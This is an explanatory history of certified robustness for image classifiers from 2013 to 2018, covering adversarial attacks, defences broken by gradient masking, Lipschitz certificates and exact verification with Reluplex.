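# Certified robustness: a history of provable defences against adversarial examples, 2013 to 2026

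## Adversarial examples, certificates and how robustness is measured

An adversarial example is an input deliberately and slightly changed so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. The best-known cases are photographs, such as a picture of a panda that a network labels a gibbon after an attacker adds a pattern too faint for a person to notice. Other kinds of model have the same weakness. *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (Mangal, Leino and colleagues, 2023) describes a recording that people hear as a question about the time but a speech recogniser transcribes as an order to cancel a meeting.

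Certified robustness is the study of classifiers that come with a proof that they resist such changes. Each proof covers one input and shows that no change below a given size, whatever method produces it, alters the network's decision. Researchers turned to proofs because attackers kept breaking defences that had none. The first bounds, in 2013, proved very little about the networks of the day. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) certified image classifiers with up to two billion parameters.

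Most of this work concerns images, and a typical result is a percentage for a given radius, norm and dataset.

### Scores, margins and perturbation balls

A network receives an image as a list of numbers, one per pixel for a grey picture and three per pixel for a colour one. Image files store these as whole numbers from 0 to 255, but researchers usually rescale them to run from 0 to 1. Perturbation sizes are therefore often written as fractions of 255. For example, a change of 8/255 moves a pixel by eight brightness steps.

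The network computes one score per class from the list x, written f₁(x), f₂(x) and so on, and predicts the class with the highest score. The margin is the highest score minus the second highest. If "cat" scores 2.0, "dog" scores 1.5 and everything else scores less, the prediction is "cat" with a margin of 0.5. An attack succeeds if it makes another class score higher than "cat".

The threat model is the set of changes an attacker may make. Nearly always it contains every perturbation δ whose size, in some norm, is at most a radius ε. Two norms dominate:

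- The ℓ2 norm, ‖δ‖₂, is ordinary straight-line length: the square root of the sum of the squared changes.
- The ℓ∞ norm, ‖δ‖∞, is the largest change to any single number.

The inputs within ε of x form a ball around x. For an input of only two numbers, the ℓ2 ball is a disc and the ℓ∞ ball is a square. An ℓ∞ limit lets the attacker change every pixel by a small amount. An ℓ2 limit restricts the combined size of the changes, so the attacker can change a few pixels a lot or many pixels a little. According to *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019), an ℓ2 radius of 1.0 allows a change of 255 steps to one pixel, 80 to each of ten pixels, 25 to each of a hundred or 8 to each of a thousand.

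The usual threat model also assumes a "white-box" attacker, who knows the network's architecture and all its parameters. *SoK*, a survey of the field (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), treats this attacker as the strongest adversary.

Norm balls only roughly capture which images look the same to a person. A slightly rotated photograph looks the same but lies far outside the usual balls. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) therefore treat robustness inside small balls as necessary but not sufficient in *RobustBench*, a public ranking of robust models.

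### Certified, true and empirical accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test inputs that a network classifies correctly. True robust accuracy at radius ε is the share of test inputs for which the network correctly classifies every point within distance ε. Nobody can compute true robust accuracy exactly for a large network, and Croce and colleagues note that the problem is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer. Researchers therefore bound it from above and below.

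An attack searches the ball for a misclassified point. If it finds one, the input is certainly not robust. If it finds none, a better attack might still succeed. The share of test inputs that stay correct under attack, the empirical robust accuracy, can therefore be too high but never too low. The standard test is AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks in which each works on the inputs that withstood the ones before. A proof errs in the opposite direction. If it succeeds, the input is robust; if it fails, the input may be robust anyway. The share of inputs that a network classifies correctly and that a proof covers is the certified accuracy. For one network, test set, norm and radius, then:

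**certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ empirical robust accuracy**

A stronger attack lowers a network's measured accuracy under attack, and a better proof raises its certified accuracy, even though the network hasn't changed. Mangal and colleagues point out that accuracy under attack depends on the date of the test, since it reflects the best attack available at the time. Papers on certified training, such as *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026), now commonly report both figures alongside clean accuracy.

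The gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack can be narrow or very wide. In *CTBENCH*, Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024) compared training methods on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255. One network trained for certification had a clean accuracy of 78.82%. They certified 64.41% of the test images, and 67.69% withstood attack, so the network's true robust accuracy lies within a range of just over three points. They also used adversarial training, which trains a network on attacked images but doesn't prove that it is robust. That network did better on clean images (88.67%) and under attack (72.41%), but its certified accuracy was about zero. The verifier failed on each of the first ten images within its limit of 1,000 seconds per image.

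On this evidence, the second network's true robust accuracy could be anywhere from roughly 0 to 72.41%. Croce and colleagues hold that the true value is typically much closer to the upper figure, so they leave lower bounds out of their ranking. If they are right, the second network is probably more robust than the first, even though only the first has proven robustness.

Certified accuracy counts only correct predictions because a stable prediction can be wrong. A classifier that answers "cat" to every image never changes its answer, so each of its predictions deserves a certificate of unlimited radius. On CIFAR-10, which has ten equally common classes, its certified accuracy is 10% at any radius. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, use a constant classifier of this sort to object more broadly that a certificate establishes only that a prediction is stable. It does not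 show whether the prediction is right or whether someone tampered with the input, and an adversarial example can itself carry a certificate. This problem does not arise on a test set, where researchers know the right labels, but it does in a deployed system, where nobody knows them.

### The simplest certificate

The shortest route to a proof uses the Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which a function can stretch the distance between two inputs. If the score vector f has Lipschitz constant L in the ℓ2 norm, then for every input x and every perturbation δ

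‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖₂ ≤ L · ‖δ‖₂.

Let v be the change in the score vector, so that the length of v is at most L · ‖δ‖₂. The lead of the predicted class a over a rival class k changes by vₐ − vₖ. For a v of fixed length, the worst case is one that lowers a and raises k by equal amounts and leaves all other scores alone. Each of the two scores then moves by ‖v‖₂/√2, and the lead shrinks by √2 · ‖v‖₂. No perturbation can therefore reduce the lead by more than √2 · L · ‖δ‖₂, and the prediction cannot change as long as

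‖δ‖₂ < margin / (√2 · L).

The right-hand side is the certified radius. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama proved the bound in this form in *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (2018). Any upper bound on L can replace L, but a looser bound gives a smaller radius.

With a margin of 0.5 and L = 1, the radius is 0.5/1.414, or about 0.35, which covers a change of 90 brightness steps to one pixel. With the same margin and L = 100,000, the radius is about 0.0000035. The smallest change that an ordinary image file can record is one step, 1/255 or about 0.0039, which is over a thousand times larger. The certificate is valid but covers no altered image that an attacker could save. Scaling up the scores does not help, because it multiplies the margin and L by the same factor.

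Bounds of that size arise easily. The Lipschitz constant of a chain of layers is at most the product of the layers' constants, and for seventeen layers that each stretch distances by at most a factor of two, that product is 131,072. The true constant equals the product only if every layer receives its input in the direction it stretches most, which rarely happens throughout a network. The tutorial *Robust Certificates for Neural Networks* (Delattre and Cao, 2025) gives the example of a 110-layer linear network whose constant is about 235 and whose product bound is about 10¹⁰. At a margin of 0.5, the certified radius is 0.0015 using the constant and 4 × 10⁻¹¹ using the product bound.

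Tsuzuku and colleagues tested a variant of the bound above on a small network for handwritten digits. After ordinary training, they could certify a median ℓ2 radius of only 0.012, while an attack needed a median perturbation of 0.97 to fool the same network. They attributed a factor of about 40 in this eighty-fold gap to slack in their estimate of the Lipschitz constant. They then trained the network to keep its margins large relative to the bound, and the median certified radius rose to 1.02, which was larger than the median perturbation the attack had needed against the original network. Much of the later progress in certification also came from changing networks to make them easier to certify.

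### Converting between norms

For a perturbation of d numbers, the two norms obey

‖δ‖∞ ≤ ‖δ‖₂ ≤ √d · ‖δ‖∞.

The left inequality becomes an equality when only one number changes, and the right one does when all of them change by the same amount. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels in three colours, so d = 3,072 and √d is about 55.4.

The most common ℓ∞ radius on CIFAR-10 is 8/255. The corners of that ball lie at an ℓ2 distance of 55.4 × 8/255, or about 1.74, where 55.4 is the square root of the 3,072 input dimensions. This distance is about twelve times the most common ℓ2 radius for Lipschitz-based certificates, which is 36/255, or 0.14. An ℓ2 certificate of 36/255 guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only 36/255 divided by 55.4, or about 0.65/255, which is less than one brightness step. An ℓ∞ certificate of 8/255 guarantees an ℓ2 radius of only 8/255, because an attacker allowed a larger ℓ2 perturbation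 could put all of it into a single pixel value.

Hu and colleagues reach a certified accuracy of 81.7% on CIFAR-10 at ℓ2 radius 36/255, and the best figure that Mao and colleagues obtain at ℓ∞ radius 8/255 is 35.41%. These figures do not show which method is better, because neither ball contains the other. Croce and Hein found in *Provable robustness against all adversarial l_p-perturbations for p ≥ 1* (2019) that networks with guarantees in a single norm had no useful guarantees in other norms unless they were trained for several norms at once.

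Converting an ℓ2 certificate to ℓ∞ can still give a strong result when the ℓ2 radius is large. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, certified CIFAR-10 images to an ℓ2 radius of 0.435, just enough to contain the ℓ∞ ball of radius 2/255. The resulting ℓ∞ certified accuracy was 68.2%, higher than any of the earlier results in their comparison. However, almost all of the region such a proof covers lies outside the ℓ∞ ball, because the ℓ∞ ball's share of the surrounding ℓ2 ball's volume falls exponentially with the input dimension d, according to *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015). The ℓ∞ radius guaranteed by a given ℓ2 radius also shrinks as images get larger. For a 224 × 224 colour image, √d is about 388, so an ℓ2 radius of 1 guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only 0.66/255.

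### Sound, complete and deterministic certificates

A certification method is *sound* if it never certifies an input that has an adversarial example within the stated radius. An unsound method proves nothing. For example, measuring the network's slope at many points near x and using the steepest as L is unsound, because the slope may be steeper between the samples, which would make the computed radius too large. Soundness matters in the final check but not necessarily in training. Several of the best methods in *CTBENCH* train on estimates that are not valid bounds, then use a sound verifier to check the finished network.

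A method is *complete* if "not verified" always means that an adversarial example exists. Given enough time, a complete verifier decides whether each input is robust. An incomplete one, such as the Lipschitz certificate above, may fail to verify inputs that are robust. Cohen and colleagues call complete methods "exact" and incomplete ones "conservative".

Complete verification is NP-complete. Li and colleagues cite a result that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee even a fixed fraction of the radius that a complete verifier would prove. In practice, researchers run complete verifiers with a time limit, as with the ten CIFAR-10 images above, and count unfinished cases as uncertified. Certified accuracy therefore depends partly on how much computing time they allow.

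*Deterministic* certificates are always correct if the method is sound and the computation correct, while *probabilistic* ones have a small chance of error. The main probabilistic example is randomised smoothing, which classifies by majority vote over noisy copies of the input and estimates the vote by sampling. Salman and colleagues set the chance of falsely certifying a non-robust input at no more than 0.1%. On a test set of 10,000 images, this means at most ten false certificates on average, and the left-hand part of the inequality holds only up to that error.

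### Datasets and usual radii

Four image collections account for most published results. MNIST contains handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10 contains small photographs in ten classes such as cats and lorries. ImageNet has 1,000 classes of full-size photographs, and TinyImageNet is a reduced version with 200 classes. In the table, the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 radii for attacks come from Croce and colleagues. The ℓ∞ radii for certificates come from Mao and colleagues. The ℓ2 radii come from Hu and colleagues for Lipschitz-based certificates, and from Cohen and colleagues and Salman and colleagues for smoothing.

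| Dataset | Numbers per image | Usual ℓ∞ radii | Usual ℓ2 radii |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 0.1 and 0.3 | vary by paper |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 2/255 and 8/255 | 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255 (Lipschitz); 0.25 to 2.25 (smoothing); 0.5 (attacks) |
| TinyImageNet | 12,288 | 1/255 | 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255 (Lipschitz) |
| ImageNet | 150,528 at 224 × 224 pixels | 4/255 (attacks) | 36/255 and 1 (Lipschitz); 0.5 to 3.0 (smoothing) |

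The radii are conventions that researchers chose so that the correct label should stay the same throughout the ball. What counts as a small radius depends on the images. The MNIST radius of 0.3 lets each pixel change by up to 76 brightness levels, which leaves a white digit on a black background legible but would spoil many photographs.

Even when two figures share a dataset, norm and radius, the difference between them may come from the random seed. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) measured how much certified robustness changes when only the seed differs between training runs. Among its own MNIST models, the standard deviation reached 28.9 percentage points, though networks trained with other methods may vary much less. The largest improvement in the eleven papers the study surveyed was 9.85 points, and none of the eleven gave a confidence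 interval. Mao and colleagues did repeat their runs and report the deviations. When a paper gives only one run, a lead of a point or two is weak evidence that one method is better than another.

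## How attacks defeated unproven defences, 2013 to 2018

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) named adversarial examples and presented the Lipschitz bounds that began the history of certification. Over the next five years, attacks improved much faster than bounds did. Researchers proposed defences and reported high accuracy against existing attacks, but stronger attacks then broke most of these defences.

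### The first attack and the first bound

Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest change r that makes a network assign a chosen wrong class l to an image x. They could not solve this problem exactly, so they minimised

c · ‖r‖ + loss(x + r, l)

while keeping every pixel between 0 and 1. The loss is the quantity that training tries to make small. It is low here when the network gives class l a high probability. The constant c sets how much the size of the change counts, and they adjusted it to find a small change that still produced the wrong label.

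The search succeeded on every image they tried. They made AlexNet, a 2012 ImageNet classifier, label photographs of various objects as ostriches with an average distortion of 0.0065, less than two brightness steps. Random noise did far less damage. On MNIST, noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, yet a network still classified 51% of them correctly. Adversarial changes about sixteen times smaller reduced accuracy to zero. Trying random perturbations is therefore a poor way to find the most damaging one.

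To explain this instability, Szegedy and colleagues bounded how far each layer of AlexNet can stretch the distance between two inputs. For a layer that multiplies its input by a weight matrix, this is the matrix's largest singular value. Setting negative outputs to zero, as AlexNet's layers then do, cannot increase distances. The paper lists bounds for five convolutional layers and three fully connected ones, and their product is

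2.75 × 10 × 7 × 7.5 × 11 × 3.12 × 4 × 4 = 792,792.

With pixels scaled from 0 to 1, the Lipschitz certificate described earlier would require a margin of about 4,400 to guarantee that changing one pixel value by one brightness step does not change AlexNet's prediction. The bound therefore certified practically nothing, though Szegedy and colleagues pointed out that a large bound does not show that adversarial examples exist. They suggested penalising the bounds during training, and later work on certification took up the idea.

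Product bounds vary greatly between networks. The 2013 figures for AlexNet multiply to 15,881 up to the last convolutional layer. *On Lipschitz Bounds of General Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) gives 2,510 for the same layers in another trained copy of AlexNet. For GoogLeNet, a deeper network, the bound is 9.67 × 10¹².

### Three attacks that follow the gradient

The 2013 search was slow. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced it with a single step, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). The gradient of the loss J lists how quickly the loss rises as each input number increases. FGSM moves every number by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss for the correct class y:

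x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, y)).

The reasoning behind FGSM starts from a linear model, which computes a weighted sum of its inputs. If there are n inputs and the weights have average size m, shifting each input by ε in the worst direction changes the sum by ε · m · n. For a full-size ImageNet picture with 150,528 numbers and an average weight of 0.01, an invisible change of one brightness step per number changes the sum by about 5.9. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks behave linearly enough to have the same weakness. At ε = 0.25 on MNIST, FGSM fooled one of their networks on 89.4% of test images. FGSM also produced the picture of a panda that a network classified as a gibbon.

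A single step works well only if the loss is close to linear across the whole ball. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard attack for a fixed ℓ∞ radius. It works as follows:

1. Start from a random point in the ball around x.
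2. Move every number by a small amount α in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Reset any number that has moved more than ε from its original value to the nearest allowed value.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, and optionally restart from other random points.

In symbols, with Π for the resetting in step 3,

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(xₜ, y))).

Taking more steps made the attack stronger on a CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues had trained to be robust. At radius 8/255, the network's accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, which takes one step, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty.

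The third attack looks for the smallest successful perturbation instead of fixing a radius. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, minimise

‖δ‖₂² + c · g(x + δ), where g(x′) = max( maxᵢ≠ₜ fᵢ(x′) − fₜ(x′), −κ ).

Here t is the class the attacker wants and the fᵢ are the class scores. The first term keeps the change small. The second term is positive until t has the highest score, and it keeps falling until t leads by κ. With κ = 0 it stops falling as soon as t ties for the highest score, while a larger κ makes the model misclassify the input more confidently. To keep pixels between 0 and 1, the attack writes each new pixel value as ½(tanh(w) + 1) and searches over w. It runs up to 10,000 optimisation steps for each of twenty values of c, which it chooses by binary search.

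Carlini and Wagner tried seven versions of g and found that the best gave perturbations about three times smaller than the worst. The usual training loss was among the poor choices. Their ℓ∞ attack could make a classifier assign any chosen label to an ImageNet picture by changing only the lowest bit of each pixel value.

### Defensive distillation and masked gradients

Carlini and Wagner built their attacks to test defensive distillation, then one of the most promising defences. Its inventors had reported that it cut the success rate of attacks from 95% to 0.5%.

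The defence changes the softmax, the last step of a classifier, which turns scores into probabilities. The probability of class i is proportional to exp(fᵢ/T), where fᵢ is the score for that class and T, the "temperature", is normally 1. The defender trains a first network at a high temperature, such as 100, then trains a second network of the same shape to reproduce the first one's probabilities at the same temperature. The defender then deploys the second network at T = 1. Because training divided its scores by 100, the network has learned to make them about 100 times larger. Carlini and Wagner found that the average total size of the scores rose from 5.8 to 482.

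A two-class example shows why this stopped attacks. If a network scores "cat" 5 points higher than "dog", then at T = 1 "dog" has a probability of about 0.7%, and an attacker can use the gradient of the loss to find which pixels to change. If both scores are multiplied by 100, the lead grows to 500 points and the probability of "dog" falls to about 10⁻²¹⁷, which rounds to zero in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. The gradient also rounds to zero, so FGSM leaves the image unchanged. But multiplying both scores by 100 doesn't change which one is higher, so exactly the same images still fool the network. Hiding the gradient that an attack uses to find adversarial examples, without removing the examples themselves, is called gradient masking.

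In July 2016, Papernot and McDaniel reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* that the defence also withstood FGSM. The same month, Carlini and Wagner showed in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* that a modified version of an existing attack produced the label they wanted on 96.4% of MNIST images. They shrank the scores again before computing the gradient and made two other small changes. In August they published new attacks that work on scores instead of probabilities and succeeded on every image. Distillation did make attacks slightly harder, raising the average ℓ2 perturbation for a randomly chosen target class from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10, where it was still invisible.

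### Ten detectors

Classifying adversarial examples correctly had proved difficult, so several groups tried to detect and reject them instead. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Carlini and Wagner tested ten such methods and evaded all of them.

Some detectors worked well against an attacker who did not know about them. One was a classifier trained with an extra class for adversarial examples, which caught 98.5% of such attacks on MNIST. When Carlini and Wagner attacked this classifier directly, they succeeded every time, and the average ℓ2 perturbation they needed rose only from 2.05 to 2.26. When the detector was a separate network, they combined it with the classifier into one function, adding a class that scored highest exactly when the detector flagged the input. Their usual attack on this function fooled both networks at once.

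Another method relied on a difference that turned out to be specific to MNIST, where border pixels are almost always exactly zero but attacks tend to make them slightly positive. The difference did not appear on CIFAR-10, and an attacker could avoid it on MNIST by leaving the border pixels unchanged.

The most resistant detector ran the network many times, randomly switching off some neurons each time, and rejected images if the answers varied. The first attack Carlini and Wagner designed for it failed, and the detector still caught 60% of adversarial examples. Their second attack minimised the average loss over many random versions of the network and succeeded 98% of the time. It needed larger perturbations, 3.68 on MNIST and about five times the usual size on CIFAR-10, where people still could not see them. The first result alone would have made the detector look fairly secure. An attack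 may fail because its loss function was badly chosen, and accuracy figures do not show whether this happened.

### The defences of ICLR 2018

By 2018 defenders commonly tested against PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences accepted that year at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference. All nine papers claimed robustness against attackers with full access to the network, but none offered a proof. Seven of the defences relied on what the paper calls obfuscated gradients, meaning that the defence's design makes gradients useless.

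They describe three forms and a way around each:

- **Shattered gradients** are missing or wrong, for example because the defence rounds pixel values. The attacker runs the real defence forwards but, when computing the gradient, replaces the rounding step with a smooth approximation. Often it is enough to pretend that the step does nothing.
- **Stochastic gradients** vary because the defence makes random choices. The attacker averages the gradient over many of them.
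- **Vanishing or exploding gradients** arise when a defence runs a long loop of computations before classifying. The attacker either rewrites the problem to avoid differentiating through the loop or approximates the loop as above.

These attacks broke six of the seven defences completely and one partly. The table gives accuracy under attack for the defences where the paper also reports the defenders' own figure. The defenders used different datasets and radii, so only the two figures within a row are comparable.

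| Defence | Dataset | Defenders' own result | Result in the 2018 study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding (a form of rounding) | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| The same, with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |
| Input transformations such as JPEG compression | ImageNet | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend (moves images towards likelier ones) | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |
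| Cascade adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 16% | 15% |
| Adversarial training with PGD | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 47% |

Defense-GAN, the partly broken defence, kept 55% accuracy on MNIST. Athalye and colleagues attribute this to practical imperfections and argue that Defense-GAN's underlying principle offers no protection. The remaining two defences did not rely on obfuscated gradients.

Masking often leaves signs. Attackers who cannot see inside a network usually craft examples on their own network and hope they transfer. They have less information than white-box attackers, so they should do worse. Tests of thermometer encoding had shown the reverse: transferred examples cut accuracy to 67%, while the white-box attack cut it only to 80%. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) mentions the same pattern in networks trained on FGSM examples. Other signs are a one-step attack that beats a many-step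 one, or an attack that fails even when it may change the image without limit. Masking can also occur without any of these signs.

### CLEVER, an estimate without a guarantee

In January 2018, *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) proposed CLEVER, a robustness score that measured the network itself instead of relying on attacks and could handle large ImageNet classifiers. CLEVER applies the Lipschitz certificate locally. For each rival class k, it divides the predicted class's lead over k by Lₖ, the Lipschitz constant of that lead within a ball around x. If the constants are exact, the smallest ratio is a certified radius, capped at the radius of the ball. But each Lₖ equals the length of the steepest gradient anywhere in the ball, which nobody could compute for a large network. To estimate it, Weng and colleagues sampled 500 batches of 1,024 random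 points, recorded the steepest gradient in each batch, and used extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, to extrapolate from those 500 values to the highest possible one.

The scores roughly matched the results of attacks. On CIFAR-10, for example, distillation raised the average ℓ2 score from 0.072 to 0.130 and the perturbation that the Carlini-Wagner attack needed from 0.195 to 0.285. For one ImageNet network, however, the score on up to 25% of images was larger than a perturbation that had already fooled the network, so it was not a lower bound for those images. Weng and colleagues noted that the differences were fairly small.

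*Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (Goodfellow, 2018) showed that the error can be arbitrarily large. Its example is an ordinary, vulnerable network with an added step that rounds each pixel value to one of 255 levels before the network receives it. Ordinary image files already contain only these levels, so the network works as before and is just as easy to fool. But a rounding function is flat almost everywhere, with sudden jumps, so its gradient at a random point is zero. CLEVER therefore treats the network as constant and rates it as highly robust.

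The certificate does not apply to a staircase function, which has no finite Lipschitz constant, so Goodfellow replaced each jump with a very steep ramp. If the ramps occupy a trillionth of each step, then with exact arithmetic there is about a 0.2% chance that any of CLEVER's 512,000 sample points has even one of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 numbers on a ramp. CLEVER will therefore almost certainly estimate the constant as zero, although the slope on a ramp is a trillion times that of the original network. Goodfellow concluded that an estimate of a bound could not be treated as a bound.

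*On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018) replied that CLEVER uses the network's scores, so the rounding that protected distilled networks does not affect it, and that because CLEVER samples many points, it is likely to sample outside small regions of masked gradient. The paper acknowledged that non-differentiable layers such as the staircase remained a concern. The reply makes CLEVER more credible as a measurement of ordinary networks, but the CLEVER score is still computed from sampled slopes, so it is unsound as a certificate.

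### Why adversarial training survived

Adversarial training goes back to the first papers on the subject. Goodfellow and colleagues trained on an equal mix of clean and FGSM images and cut the error on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues found that at large radii such training gave no robustness to PGD, because a network can overfit to the narrow set of examples that a one-step attack produces. They instead aimed to choose the network's parameters θ to minimise the average of

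max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of J(θ, x + δ, y),

the highest loss anywhere in the ball. During training, PGD searches for that maximum on each image, and the network then learns from the image PGD has found. Their CIFAR-10 network trained on seven-step PGD at radius 8/255. It needed to be large, since small networks sometimes gave up and predicted the same class for every image.

The result held up because the training reduced the number of adversarial examples without stopping gradients from leading attackers to those that remained. Athalye and colleagues found none of their warning signs and could not lower the published accuracy. They also found that adding thermometer encoding to adversarial training lowered accuracy under attack from 47% to 30%, because the network with the encoding had been trained against a weaker attack. Mądry and colleagues offered evidence that PGD was finding nearly the worst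 points, since it reached very similar losses from 100,000 random starts around the same image.

Mądry and colleagues did not prove that their networks were robust, and acknowledged that their experiments could not rule out isolated points with a much higher loss. The measured accuracy also depended on how many steps and runs the attack used. On MNIST at radius 0.3, it fell from 93.2% with one run of forty steps to 89.3% with twenty runs of a hundred steps each. Nobody could tell from these results how much further a later attack, such as AutoAttack, would lower the accuracy.

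A proof requires an upper bound on the maximum. Athalye and colleagues left two other ICLR 2018 papers out of their tests because of their claims of provable security.

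## The first certificates for small networks, 2017 to 2018

In 2017 researchers began to prove useful robustness guarantees, though only for small networks. Some methods checked a network exactly but slowly, while others computed a looser bound quickly enough to use in training. By the end of the year, Wong and Kolter had trained an MNIST network and proved that no ℓ∞ attack of radius 0.1 could raise its test error above 5.82%.

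### A Lipschitz bound for one image

The product bound of 2013 gives one constant for all inputs. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, replaced it with a constant for the neighbourhood of a single image. They argued that an ideal robust classifier is almost flat within each class and changes sharply only at the boundaries between classes. Its steepest slope is then at a boundary, and is a poor estimate of its slope near images far from any boundary.

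The certificate has the same form as the CLEVER score, which appeared later. If c is the predicted class and Lₖ(R) is the steepest slope of its lead over class k within distance R of x, the prediction cannot change as long as

‖δ‖₂ < min( R, minₖ (f_c(x) − fₖ(x)) / Lₖ(R) ).

A larger R raises the first term but can also raise Lₖ(R), so Hein and Andriushchenko searched for the R that gave the largest radius. Their result is a proof because they bounded the slopes from above, whereas CLEVER only samples them.

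They computed the bound for networks with one hidden layer. The input to a hidden neuron with weight vector u can change by at most R · ‖u‖₂ within the ball, which limits how steep that neuron's response can be. Combining these limits for all the neurons gives a bound on Lₖ(R). The computation grows rapidly in deeper networks, because nearly every path through the network has to be treated separately.

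On networks with 1,024 hidden neurons, the radii from a global constant averaged 13% to 69% of those from the local constant, depending on the dataset and the training method. Hein and Andriushchenko also trained networks with a penalty on the slopes at the training images. This enlarged the guarantees on MNIST with little or no loss of accuracy, but the guarantees on CIFAR-10 did not improve significantly.

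### Reluplex and exact verification

Most image classifiers use rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU computes z, a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, and outputs max(0, z). It is "on" if z is positive and "off" otherwise. For a fixed set of "on" neurons, the network is a linear function, and its minimum over an ℓ∞ ball is easy to find.

Take an image of two pixels, x₁ and x₂, both 0.5, and an attacker who may change each by up to 0.1. Two neurons output

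h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) and h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂),

and the correct class leads its only rival by 0.35 − h₁ − h₂. On the clean image both neurons output zero, so the lead is 0.35. Under attack there are four cases:

- If both neurons are off, the lead stays at 0.35.
- If only the first is on, h₁ is at most 0.2, so the lead is at least 0.15.
- If only the second is on, h₂ is at most 0.2, so the lead is again at least 0.15.
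- If both are on, h₁ + h₂ = 2x₁ − 1, which is at most 0.2, so the lead is at least 0.15.

The image is therefore robust. But a network with n ReLUs can have up to 2ⁿ cases, which is about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 ReLUs.

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, presented an algorithm that avoids most of these cases. It extends the simplex method, a standard way to solve systems of linear inequalities. The user describes the network and the failure to look for, such as a rival class with the highest score. Each ReLU has two variables, one for its input and one for its output, and the algorithm lets them disagree for a while:

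1. Set all variables to zero.
2. Use simplex steps to correct any variable that is outside its permitted range.
3. Find a ReLU whose output variable does not equal max(0, input), change one of the two to match the other, and return to step 2.
4. If the same ReLU has needed five corrections, split the problem into one case where it is on and one where it is off.

The search ends with either a counterexample or a proof that none exists. As it searches, the algorithm narrows the ranges of the variables, which often fixes a ReLU as either on or off. Katz and colleagues found that splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs was often enough to settle all the others.

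They also proved that verifying such properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. The proof turns any instance of 3-SAT, a standard hard problem in logic, into a network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the question is whether some choice of true and false satisfies all of them. With 1 for true and 0 for false, one ReLU is enough to compute a clause:

1 − max(0, 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃)).

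For each clause of a 3-SAT formula, the network computes a value that equals 1 if at least one of the clause's three terms is true and 0 if none is. It computes "not q" as 1 − q and adds up the values of the n clauses, so its output can reach n only if the formula has a solution. Extra neurons keep the inputs close to 0 or 1. A fast method for deciding whether the output can reach n would therefore also solve 3-SAT and every other problem in NP quickly.

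Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on 45 networks from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network has 300 ReLUs, while earlier verification tools had handled only networks with 10 to 20 hidden neurons. Each takes five numbers that describe the positions, headings and speeds of two aircraft, and scores five possible instructions, such as "strong left". Together the networks take up less than three megabytes and could replace a lookup table of more than two gigabytes.

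Reluplex proved that 42 of the networks never report "clear of conflict" in certain situations where the other aircraft is directly ahead. It also found an input on which one network's output differed from the lookup table. In a test of adversarial robustness, it proved that three of five inputs had no adversarial example within an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1 and found an adversarial example for each of the other two. For the hardest of those three inputs, the proof took four hours at radius 0.1 but six seconds at radius 0.01.

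Reluplex uses floating-point arithmetic. Katz and colleagues monitored the rounding error but acknowledged that this does not guarantee soundness. Researchers still build on the algorithm, for example in *Conv-Reluplex* (2026), a verification framework for convolutional networks.

### How far adversarial training moves the nearest adversarial example

An exact verifier can also measure the distance to the nearest adversarial example by checking whether one exists within some radius, then repeating the check with larger or smaller radii until the distance is known precisely enough. Carlini, Katz and colleagues used Reluplex this way in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (2017) to test adversarial training with PGD. Until then, the only evidence for that defence was that it had withstood attacks.

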